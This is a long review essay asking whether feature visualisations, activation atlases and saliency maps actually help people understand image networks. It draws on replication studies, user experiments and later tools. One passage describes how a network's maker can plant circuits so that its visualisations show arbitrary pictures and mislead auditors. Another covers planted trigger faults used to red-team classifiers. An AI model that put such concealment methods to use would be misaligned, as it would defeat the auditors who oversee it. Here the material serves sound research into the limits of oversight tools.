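In the first experiment, 156 students read three invented news articles about brain research, all with faulty reasoning. One concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic activate the same part of the brain. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with text only, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. Articles with a brain image got the highest ratings. In the second experiment, 128 students rated articles with a brain image slightly higher than articles with an equally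 colourful map of brain activity. This difference (t = 1.85) is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test.

In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Those who saw it with a brain image agreed more strongly that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector. The standardised effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

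Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people in all. They recruited online workers, university and school students, and members of the public. Everyone received the BBC article, and people were randomly chosen to see the image. The difference in agreement between the groups ranged from −0.06 to 0.32 points on the four-point scale. When they pooled their results with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment.

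The small size of the original experiment helps to explain the gap. Ratings in the replications typically had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.07 points against that much variation would require more than a thousand people in each group, and McCabe and Castel had about 54.

Michael and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, but *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several further studies that also failed to replicate the original findings. Written neuroscience had a larger effect than brain images. In five more experiments, Michael and colleagues tested bad explanations of psychological findings with and without irrelevant neuroscience. When these were pooled with an earlier study, adding the neuroscience raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23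 to 0.57.

Other accounts overstated the claim about seductive images. McCabe and Castel had called their effects small to medium, and Michael and colleagues say they did not exaggerate. But Colorado State University (2007), McCabe's employer, headlined its press release "Brain Images Make Cognitive Research More Believable", though the release also quotes McCabe's hope that people will think more before making sensational claims. A medical author later wrote that brain images "can be extremely misleading".

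Atlases might still persuade readers. Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain scan may help a lay reader no more than an ink blot would, because the reader can't connect it with anything familiar. They cite research in which pictures that do connect with prior knowledge improved comprehension, and note that people tend to take a feeling of ease as a sign of truth. Feature visualisations contain recognisable ears, fur and leaves, so they might have an effect that brain scans lack. An experimenter could test this by showing people the same claims about a network, some of them false, with an atlas, with a bar chart or with text alone. Until someone does, the idea that these pictures persuade is a guess, and the evidence from brain scans gives it little support.

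### Press releases and publicity

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerated news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tested whether this blame is justified for health research. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the journal article. They ranked claims about causes on a seven-point scale, on which "can increase cancer risk" is stronger than "might increase" but weaker than "increases".

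| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News with it, if the release had it | News with it, if the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Stronger causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Claims about humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of exaggerated news in the two situations. For causal claims, 81% is equivalent to odds of about 4.3 to 1 and 18% to odds of about 0.2 to 1, so the first is about 20 times as high. Roughly seven in ten news stories with exaggerated causal claims followed a press release that already contained the exaggeration.

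The study is observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated news. Some journal articles may lead both press officers and journalists to the same misreading. Still, Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible, because they usually help to draft press releases and approve them before publication. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The link held for causal claims (82% against 16%) and for claims about humans (72% against 9%), but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition of exaggerated advice was too broad, since it would include a sensible reminder not to eat too much chocolate.

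The atlas only partly fits this pattern. The article already contained the phrase "human-interpretable overview", which went beyond the evidence, and Carter copied it into Google's post. A method that takes the article as its baseline would miss this overclaim. Authors writing for OpenAI gave the 93% figure without an average and drew the analogy with unfair bias. But journalists made the firm statements about causes, and "Used by" came from a blog.

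The usual explanation for exaggeration is that it attracts publicity. Sumner and colleagues blame growing competition and self-promotion among universities, and the pressure on journalists to produce more in less time. In their data, however, news stories followed 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Bratton and colleagues found 57% and 56%. They also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so the effect may vary by country or period. Even if exaggeration doesn't attract coverage, people could exaggerate because they believe it does.

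*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* suggests that the practice can change. The share of press releases with overstated causes fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the British study attracted wide publicity. According to the paper, other factors or ordinary fluctuation could account for the fall.

All these figures concern health research. Interpretability researchers have similar reasons to want attention, and they also compete on novelty, but the record of the atlas contains no direct evidence of motive. OpenAI's post closes by inviting readers to apply for a job, so it was meant to attract recruits as well as to inform. Olah and Schubert also write there that the atlases "worked better than we anticipated", and enthusiasm would explain their wording just as well as ambition does.

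## Do the pictures help people understand a network or find its faults?

Neither Distill article tested its displays on users, but other researchers have since tested the methods behind them. In some experiments, people look at pictures of what activates a unit and predict how it will respond to a new image. In others, researchers hide a known fault in a network and count how many people find it using a tool. None of the experiments below used an activation atlas, so they provide only indirect evidence about atlases, through tests of the methods atlases are built from, feature visualisation and attribution.

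### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Borowski and colleagues studied GoogLeNet, the network in both Distill articles, and made their synthetic pictures with a method that Olah and others had published in 2017. Each trial concerns one unit, here a whole channel, and runs as follows:

1. On one side of the screen the participant sees nine pictures that excite the unit strongly, and on the other side nine that excite it very little.
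2. In the middle are two photographs. One excites the unit strongly and the other hardly at all.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think excites the unit, clicking 1, 2 or 3 beneath it to show how confident they are.
4. The screen gives the right answer, and the next trial begins.

If the nine exciting pictures were full of black and yellow stripes, and the two photographs showed a wasp and a bathtub, most people would pick the wasp. Someone who saw no pattern would guess and be right half the time. The score is the percentage of trials that people get right, so the chance level is 50%.

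Ten participants scored 82% with synthetic pictures at the sides and 92% with photographs chosen from ImageNet because they strongly excited the unit. They scored close to chance with nothing at the sides, so the synthetic pictures clearly helped, but less than the photographs, which the experimenters had included as a simple baseline. People were also more confident with photographs and, on the trials they got right, almost four seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment, where 23 participants scored 72% with synthetic pictures and 91% with photographs.

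Most readers of a paper get fewer than eighteen pictures. The semantic dictionaries of 2018 had one small picture for each channel. When Borowski and colleagues showed participants only one strongly activating picture, the scores fell to about 65% for a synthetic picture and 73% for a photograph. This condition is the closest to the Distill displays, and 65% is only 15 points better than guessing.

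People did slightly better on units that Olah and others had picked out as readable than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, so there was little evidence that papers print unusually readable units. With ten participants, however, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Participants who knew image networks well scored no better than lay people, which suggests that expertise does not help much in reading the pictures.

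The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the images in the middle were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural images. That is a good answer for the Distill articles, which also concerned photographs. The score is also limited because it measures whether people recognise a match, which they can do without being able to say what the unit detects. The experimenters admit that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

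### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In theory, synthetic pictures isolate what a unit responds to better than photographs do, because optimisation adds only what raises the unit's activation. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs of dogs can't show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered part of the photograph with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. A program tried every position for the square and kept the two copies that produced the unit's lowest and highest activation. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should pick the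 copy in which the eyes are visible.

The experimenters divided 250 online workers into five groups. The first group saw synthetic pictures, the second saw photographs, the third saw five photographs and four synthetic pictures, and the fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference pictures.

The group given no pictures still scored 60%, because parts of an image differ in how likely they are to matter. The simple rule of picking the copy in which the main object is still visible scored 63% without any knowledge of the unit. Synthetic pictures raised people's score to 67%. Each worker did 18 scored trials, so the gain over no pictures was a little more than one extra correct answer. The other three kinds of picture did just as well, at 66% to 67%. The two lead authors took the test themselves and beat the online workers by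 only 1 to 6 points.

| Task, on GoogLeNet | Chance | No pictures | Synthetic pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph excites the unit? (10 people) | 50% | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same task, second experiment (23 people) | 50% | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| The same task with a single reference picture | 50% | Not tested | About 65% | 73% |
| Which covered copy excites the unit more? | 50% | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

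This result only weakly supports the idea that synthetic pictures reveal causes. It doesn't refute the idea, because a square of fixed size often can't cover just the part that matters, and people's scores varied greatly between units, from very good on a few to barely above chance on many.

A later version of the task had a somewhat more encouraging result. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports on 174 online participants who did the task for three networks in four conditions, including a control without pictures. Both the kind of picture and the network affected the odds of a correct answer. Better methods of drawing the pictures can therefore help, although a statistically significant effect can still be small.

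### Larger networks and newer pictures

There were reasons to hope that networks newer than GoogLeNet would be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so it might not need to use one unit to represent several unrelated features. Networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave the two-photograph task to more than 1,900 online workers, using 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of a million. With photographs as the reference pictures, people scored about 80% on all nine. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. People scored higher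 with photographs than with synthetic pictures on every network tested with both.

Researchers had tuned feature visualisation mainly on GoogLeNet, which might put the other networks at a disadvantage. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings automatically for each network, but they could not revisit every choice. One network was trained to resist small deceptive changes to its input, which earlier work had suggested would make its synthetic pictures clearer. The pictures were clearer, and people scored higher with them than with the ordinary version's, but photographs still helped far more.

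The most damaging result came when the experimenters made the task slightly harder. Until then, the two photographs in the middle had been the ones that excited the unit most and least. For two of the networks, the experimenters replaced them with less extreme ones, taking the exciting photograph from the 99th percentile. That photograph is still a strong example, since only about 10,000 in a million images excite the unit more. Yet scores with photographs as references dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic pictures fell nearly to chance. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the less extreme photographs belonged to a separate kind of behaviour, which would make the harder test unfair. They found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of a second group.

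Someone who has studied the pictures can thus often spot an extreme example without knowing how the unit treats ordinary ones, and most photographs a network classifies are ordinary for any given unit. This limits what people can conclude from an attractive picture much more than the gap between 82% and 92% does.

Newer work has changed both the pictures and the questions put to participants. *VITAL* (2025) presents a method for making feature visualisations whose statistics are closer to those of real images, and tests it on 58 people. Participants rated how well a picture matched a word and how well it matched photographs that excited the same unit, then described a picture in their own words without a hint. In the last task, which is closest to real use, VITAL's median similarity score was more than 0.2 above that of the older methods. This is good evidence of progress among synthetic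 pictures, but it comes from the method's inventors, so an independent replication would be valuable.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) extends the work to large general-purpose vision models and to features that sparse autoencoders found in them. On each trial, people see a feature's visualisation, the images that activate it most strongly, and heat maps showing where in those images it is active. Some then click where they expect the feature to appear in a new image, and others describe it in words. Both tasks demand more than choosing between two photographs. Like Zimmermann and colleagues in 2023, the paper concludes that a more capable network is not automatically more interpretable.

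Some recent studies ask people for judgements rather than predictions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asked 16 participants whether each feature they saw was interpretable, and they answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) collected people's preferences for 1,000 pairs of units to test an automatic score of how closely a unit sticks to one concept. Such judgements are useful for ranking features, but Borowski and colleagues found that people differ widely over which pictures seem intuitive.

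Prediction experiments are not very expensive, although cost is one reason researchers settle for ratings. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about US$25,000. Researchers could test a claim about a few dozen units for a small fraction of that.

### When the picture and the unit disagree

People might also read a picture perfectly and still be wrong about the network, if the picture misrepresents the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone can build this error into a network on purpose. They started with two existing units, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to doughnuts. They then added a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 if the network's input is a photograph and 0 if it is a synthetic picture. A new unit, A, combines them:

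B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large number, say 100. For a photograph of a feather, F might be 5 and D might be 1. Since E is 1, B is max(0, 1 − 100), which is 0, and C is 5, so A is 5, the same as the feather unit. When a researcher runs feature visualisation on A, the program starts from noise, so E is 0, C is 0 and A equals D. The program can raise A only by raising D, so it draws a doughnut. Anyone who trusts the picture will wrongly believe that A detects doughnuts, when it detects feathers in photographs.

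Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to all the output units of GoogLeNet, which let them swap the pictures around as they liked or replace them with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using a different method on another network, they made all 512 units in a layer produce nearly the same picture with no loss of accuracy.

A company could in principle use this to hide something from an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know whether that will be realistic. But the possibility means an auditor who did not train the network can't treat its feature visualisations as proof of anything.

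Most networks contain no such circuit, so the team also ran a check on an unaltered GoogLeNet. They used its output units because their meaning is known. The "cat" unit, for example, should respond to cats. If a synthetic picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as a photograph of a cat does. The team scaled this similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic pictures scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a synthetic cat resembled a real cat there about as little as a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third.

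Geirhos and colleagues infer that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which covers the output units of one network and one way of making the pictures. A picture can also activate a unit through an unusual path in the network and still tell people something true about the unit, and the participants who scored 82% had learned something. The check does undermine the more specific claim that the picture for a class shows the steps by which the network recognises that class in a photograph.

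The team also proves a theorem about what such pictures can guarantee. Suppose a unit's activation lies between 0 and 1, and feature visualisation supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. A person who ignores the images and guesses 0.5 for every new input is never wrong by more than 0.5. The theorem states that if the person knows nothing else about the network, no way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, because many different functions share the same highest and lowest points. This rules out a guarantee for networks in general, but people might still predict well on the units and photographs they meet in practice. How well they predict has to be measured, as it was in the experiments with participants.

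### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

People usually want to understand a unit for some further purpose, such as finding out that a model has learned a shortcut. Earlier papers had shown saliency maps exposing shortcuts, such as a classifier's use of background snow to recognise wolves. But the researchers who report these cases often already know or suspect what is wrong.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, removed that advantage by planting the faults themselves. They added a signal (a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class, so that the model would learn to rely on it. They confirmed the fault by adding the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They called a model faulty if this moved more than 85% of the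 images to the class the signal was planted in, and normal if every signal moved fewer than 10%.

They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess a classifier of dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of two groups was told beforehand that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Some participants saw saliency maps. Some saw TCAV scores, which estimate how much a class depends on a concept that the user has to name, such as stripes. Others saw the training images that most influenced an answer, and a control group saw only the model's predictions.

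| Median recommendation (1 to 5) | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group without a warning rejected the faulty model, and among those with a warning, only the people using TCAV did. Adebayo and colleagues therefore call the methods ineffective against unknown faults. That is a fair judgement of whether the tools would have stopped a bad model, but it leaves out a smaller effect. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a 4, while those who saw saliency maps gave it a 3 and still gave the normal model a 4. The maps made people more doubtful of the faulty model, though not enough to reject it.

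Saliency maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps for images containing the tag with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score far below 0.1. For the dog classifier and the simplest kind of map, the similarity was 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it ignored the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model relied on it. With the blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

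*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. If explanations of faulty and normal models differ measurably, they contain useful information, but it remains to be shown that a person would notice the difference and interpret it correctly.

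Other tests from that time suggest partial success. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, checked whether visualisations of abnormally trained models differ from those of normal ones. Existing methods exposed models that behaved very abnormally but struggled to detect subtler faults, and they often failed to identify the images that triggered the abnormal behaviour. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo explanation as a control, since people may change their decisions in response to anything that looks like an explanation. In their large experiment, real attributions were of marginal use and sometimes led to worse decisions.

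### Twelve planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify what was wrong with a network, whereas users in the dog-breed study had to decide whether something was wrong. The researchers trained an ImageNet classifier to make 12 specific mistakes, each with its own trigger. A smiley-face sticker anywhere in the image made it answer "bullfrog" in 96% of cases. Redrawing the image in the texture of elephant skin always made it answer "ice cream". It answered "cicada" for 31% of photographs containing a fork. The fork is the most realistic of these triggers, because ordinary networks also learn to associate forks with other things, usually food.

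The main test covered feature visualisation and other methods that synthesise images, none of which need examples of the fault. For each mistake, a method produced pictures of whatever pushed the network towards the wrong answer, and participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each of the nine methods was tested on a different group of 100 participants, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine.

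No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. This is still far better than guessing, and the methods differed a great deal:

- Feature visualisation in the style of Olah's 2017 method showed no convincing sign of success. Another version, which uses a small network to draw the picture, was among the best when applied to the output unit for the wrong answer.
- Visualising units inside the network, the ones that contributed most to the wrong answer, was less effective than visualising the output unit. Casper and colleagues suspect that the network recognises a trigger through combinations of units, and that single units add distractions.
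- Two methods that optimise deceptive patches did well, as did Casper's automated search for natural patches.
- Nothing worked for the four triggers that change the style of the whole image.

People did best overall when shown the pictures from all nine methods, but the margin was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues recommend using a variety of methods rather than searching for a single best one.

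They also tested 16 attribution tools on a much easier task, using images that already contained a trigger patch, which a good saliency map should highlight. Most of the tools struggled to beat an edge detector, a program that marks outlines and has no access to the network. If a tool does no better than that, its result is not evidence that its map depends on what the network learned.

The test was easier than real debugging because participants knew there was a fault and chose the answer from eight options. It was also easier because training usually links a planted trigger to its mistake more strongly than it links a natural shortcut to one. But it was harder in that participants could not check a suspicion by trying it on the network. Casper and colleagues are unsure how strongly failure on the test counts against a tool.

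Casper and colleagues later ran a public competition on the same 12 faults. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the entries set a new record, but its summary says that helping people to diagnose such faults reliably "remains challenging".

### Do these tests miss what experts do?

A defender of feature visualisation can answer that these experiments test the wrong activity. Online workers in the covering task spent four to nine seconds on a trial. A researcher exploring a network may spend weeks on it, look at many units and their connections, combine the pictures with other evidence, and test anything that looks odd. Borowski and colleagues describe this as a "natural science" approach, which some researchers favour over testing each explanation method on people. They also concede that their task doesn't measure how useful the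 pictures are for other purposes, such as comparing networks.

Much of this reply is right. Exploration needs only an occasional good idea, provided that ideas are quick to check. "Activation Atlas" reported that some of the patches suggested by its maps had no effect, but this did little harm because pasting a patch into a photograph takes moments. An average score over random units is almost no help in predicting how often a map will yield something like the baseball. Most of the tests also examine one unit at a time, while an atlas shows combinations. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their approach assumes that single units carry the features.

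Even Geirhos and colleagues, the harshest critics here, call feature visualisation a useful tool for analysing hidden layers and recommend it for exploratory work, though not for confirming a hypothesis. They also point out that Olah and others had long advised combining the pictures with examples from the dataset, and had written in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

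Despite this reply, the synthetic pictures still need a baseline. An explorer can look at photographs too, and they are easier to obtain. When participants in the covering task saw both kinds together, they did no better than with photographs alone. Expertise did not make synthetic pictures more useful than photographs either, in the tasks that measured its effect. It might do so over weeks of work with a display such as an atlas, but this is a prediction that the defenders would need to test. A fair test would give one group of specialists an atlas and another the photographs that most strongly activate each unit, then compare how many planted faults each group finds in a week.

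Nor does the reply help with claims about auditing or confidence, because an auditor, unlike an explorer, also acts on finding nothing.

### What can a paper promise?

Experiments on image networks support the claim that feature visualisations help people recognise images that strongly excite a unit, though usually less than example photographs do. They don't support the stronger claim that the pictures let people understand what the unit does, because people almost entirely lost this ability when the images were slightly less extreme. Researchers with a new method can claim more if they have tested their pictures against photographs, and on ordinary images as well as extreme ones.

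Researchers can also reasonably say that such pictures may suggest faults that ordinary tests would miss, and that every suggestion needs an experiment. The 2019 claim that atlases can reveal where a model goes wrong is still defensible in this limited form. The accompanying claim, that atlases can help to build confidence in a model, looks weaker than it did then. A clean-looking display is weak evidence that a model is sound, because a network's maker can have it produce any pictures they like while it behaves differently on photographs, and because no tool in the test with 12 known faults led people to the trigger even half the time.

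The claims made for saliency maps should be narrower. The maps can help confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a visible shortcut, such as a tag in the image, if the user tests them on images that contain the shortcut and repeats the test with a model known not to rely on it. Without that second model, a highlighted tag could be a false alarm.

Researchers can still make ambitious proposals. In 2018, it was reasonable to suggest that better displays might one day support human oversight. Since 2020, however, anyone who proposes such a use for synthetic pictures has needed to show that they work better than a page of photographs, which is easy to produce. A paper that omits this comparison gives readers no reason to prefer the new display.

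## What became of the uses proposed in 2018 and 2019?

The weak results for synthetic pictures don't rule out the uses proposed in the Distill papers, because other methods can often serve the same purpose. The proposals had no deadlines, so none of them is overdue. We can still check whether each use exists by 2026, and whether anyone achieved it by the proposed method.

### Painting with concepts

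*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* proposed painting with cells of an atlas, a "palette of concepts rather than colors". It compared this with existing "GAN painting", which let people paint with a fixed list of concepts using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a kind of image generator. The new palette would contain whatever the network had learned, whether or not anyone had a name for it.

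The first tools for painting with an open-ended palette used text descriptions. *Paint by Word* (Bau, Andonian and colleagues, 2021) let a user mark part of a generated image and type a description such as "rustic" or "happy dog". The program then searched for a change to that region that fitted the text. It combined a GAN with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image. The "paint-with-words" feature in *eDiff-I* (2022) generates a whole picture from several text labels placed on a canvas. *PromptPaint* (Chung and Adar, 2023) lets people mix text prompts like paints and apply them to different areas.

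Bau and colleagues also found that when they used ordinary gradient-based optimisation to match "a yellow bird flying through the air", CLIP's score kept rising while the image looked less and less like a flying bird. They switched to a method that samples many candidates, and people judged its results more realistic in about three comparisons out of four. The 2019 atlas proposal relied on a similar optimisation step, but used a classifier to score the image and had no generator to keep it realistic. It would probably have had at least as much trouble producing realistic pictures, though it was not limited to those.

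A tool much closer to their idea appeared in 2025. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the company's tool Paint With Ember. Its palette consists of features that a sparse autoencoder found inside SDXL-Turbo, a diffusion model. Such models generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps, and SDXL-Turbo needs only one to four.

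### How Paint With Ember works

The tool intervenes in an early block of SDXL-Turbo, where the model settles most of the picture's composition. It works as follows:

1. In this block, the model divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each with its own activation vector.
2. The sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector using a few of its 10,240 learned features, about ten per patch on average. This gives a table S with 256 rows, one per patch, and 10,240 columns.
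3. Non-negative matrix factorisation groups the features into weighted "factors", the rows of H in S ≈ WH, and W gives each factor's strength in every patch. Three to eight factors usually give the most intuitive division of a picture.
4. A language model that can read images labels the factors, for example "galloping horse" and "grassy field". The user can now choose them as brushes.
5. Painting raises a factor's strength in the chosen patches, dragging moves those strengths, and erasing removes them. The user can also edit H, which changes the concept itself.
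6. The tool converts the edited table back into activations, and the rest of SDXL-Turbo draws a picture from them.

Suppose a "horse" factor contains 0.6 of a mane feature and 0.4 of a leg feature. Painting it at strength 5 gives each chosen patch 3 units of mane and 2 of leg. The autoencoder stores a direction in activation space for each feature, so the tool adds 3 times the mane direction and 2 times the leg direction. The later blocks then have to turn this into a horse that fits the rest of the scene.

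The factors matter because single features are often too narrow. Goodfire found no single feature for a whole cat's head, but a factor that blended features such as eyes and fur could paint a whole head. Painting with only the strongest feature in that factor produced a strange creature. Other features represent actions. Painting "fighting" between two animals made them face each other and bare their teeth. Goodfire chose these examples and gives no success rate.

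Step 3 comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, as Goodfire acknowledges. The method was used in 2018 to make a classifier's activations easier to read, and Goodfire used it in 2025 to make the brushes. Goodfire also offers a map of the 10,240 features, which shows a small generated picture for each and was laid out with the same program as the atlas. Clicking on some of the features opens the painting tool with that feature loaded, which is very close to the proposal of dipping a brush into an atlas.

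Goodfire's tool differs from the proposal mainly in the network it uses. An atlas is made from a classifier, which turns pictures into labels, so producing pictures from its activations required optimisation. SDXL-Turbo already turns activations into pictures. Goodfire's features also come from a sparse autoencoder, whereas each cell of an atlas holds an average that can't be separated into its parts. A Goodfire user can turn down the "sailboat" part of a boat and turn up "ship with large sails".

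Some features are active only in the corners of an image or along its top edge, and Goodfire says that the feature visualisations and labels for these are often uninterpretable or misleading.

### Does painting with features work better than simpler methods?

The best measurements come from Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, who trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and built a painting app of their own. Their app adds one feature at a time:

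new update = old update + α · M · f

The update is what a block of the network adds to a patch's activations, f is the feature's direction, M is 1 where the user has painted and 0 elsewhere, and α is the strength of the brush.

To test the features, the researchers generated pairs of pictures from nearly identical prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny. They transferred features from one picture to the other and measured how far the transfer moved the result towards the new prompt and how much of the original picture it disturbed. Sparse autoencoder features gave a better trade-off than single neurons in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere. Sparse autoencoder features also beat a cruder method that transfers the activations whole.

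This is a more demanding comparison than either Distill article made for its displays. But Surkov and colleagues call the crude method "highly effective", which is a reason not to exaggerate the margin over it. Both measurements were automatic, and nobody compared the features with painting by text labels or asked whether artists got the picture they wanted sooner.

Goodfire did some user testing and found that people enjoyed its tool more when the text prompt controlled only the style, because a prompt could conflict with the painted canvas. The tool therefore used words to control style, which "Activation Atlas" had suggested doing with learned features. Learned features can also do this. Surkov and colleagues found that one later block of SDXL-Turbo mostly handles colour, texture and style, and that its features worked for changing them.

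People outside Goodfire could try Paint With Ember. Bissell (2025), in *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, a talk by a Goodfire employee, demonstrated it by painting a pyramid, moving it around and replacing it with a lion's face. According to the published write-up, the demonstration has since closed, and Goodfire deprecated its sparse autoencoder demo interface and API in February 2026. The write-up gives no reason, so the closure doesn't show that users disliked the tool. Goodfire also released the autoencoder for others to use. The public demo of *One-Step is Enough* is for research purposes only and carries the warning "Not all brushes mix well with all images". The evidence shows demonstrations of painting with learned features, but not lasting use in anyone's work.

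### Searching and summarising image collections

Carter and colleagues wanted people to search for images with pictures from an atlas, because words are often a poor way to specify visual detail. Search by meaning later became possible, but it used words. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, turns both text and images into vectors that a program can compare. To search a collection, the program scores every image against a typed description and returns the best matches. Bau and colleagues describe such a model as an image retrieval network, although they used it to guide painting.

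The argument about words still has some force, because a typed query can't easily express "this particular shimmer on the water". CLIP partly solves this, since people can also search with an example image, but they need a suitable image and can't specify which aspect of it matters.

Learned features might help with this. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* describes a browsable library of features extracted from CLIP's image vectors, including golden retrievers, image borders and "there being two of something". The project used them to edit images. The demo of *One-Step is Enough* lets a visitor pick a feature and see the images that activate it most. This is a small-scale search by learned feature, though the demo uses it to explain the feature. To test whether such a search is useful, someone would need to ask people to find given pictures in a large collection, using features,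 typed descriptions or example images, and compare the results.

What became of dataset summaries is less clear. Carter and colleagues compared an atlas to a histogram, a chart that counts how often each value occurs. Sparse autoencoders offer a natural way to make a histogram of learned concepts, by running a collection of images through a network and counting the images in which each feature is active. This would also avoid the atlas's problem of averaging unlike activations. But none of the projects above used its features to describe an unfamiliar dataset, and Goodfire's map shows what an autoencoder learned from a model, not how often each feature appears in a collection. The tools to make such a summary exist, but it would need the comparison with random photographs that the atlas lacked.

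### Comparing two models

Both Distill articles proposed comparing models, but the atlas article acknowledged that its maps were unsuitable for this. The 2018 article had already explained that two networks do not number their units in the same way, so a comparison first has to find which parts correspond. It also cited research on directions that keep their meaning across many images, and suggested that these directions could help.

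Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a method that follows this suggestion rather closely. Olah was one of the authors. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. If a(x) and b(x) are the models' activation vectors for the same text x, it looks for

a(x) ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) · uᵢ  and  b(x) ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ

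leaving out constant terms. The number fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is, and it is the same in both equations. The vectors uᵢ and vᵢ show how each model represents the feature. If both are long, the models share it. If uᵢ is close to zero and vᵢ is long, the feature seems to exist only in the second model. A researcher who compares a chatbot with the model it was trained from can then look at the second kind of feature for whatever the extra training added.

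Lindsey and colleagues labelled their note preliminary and asked readers to treat it like results presented at a lab meeting. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* soon reproduced the note's core results on two versions of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and released the code.

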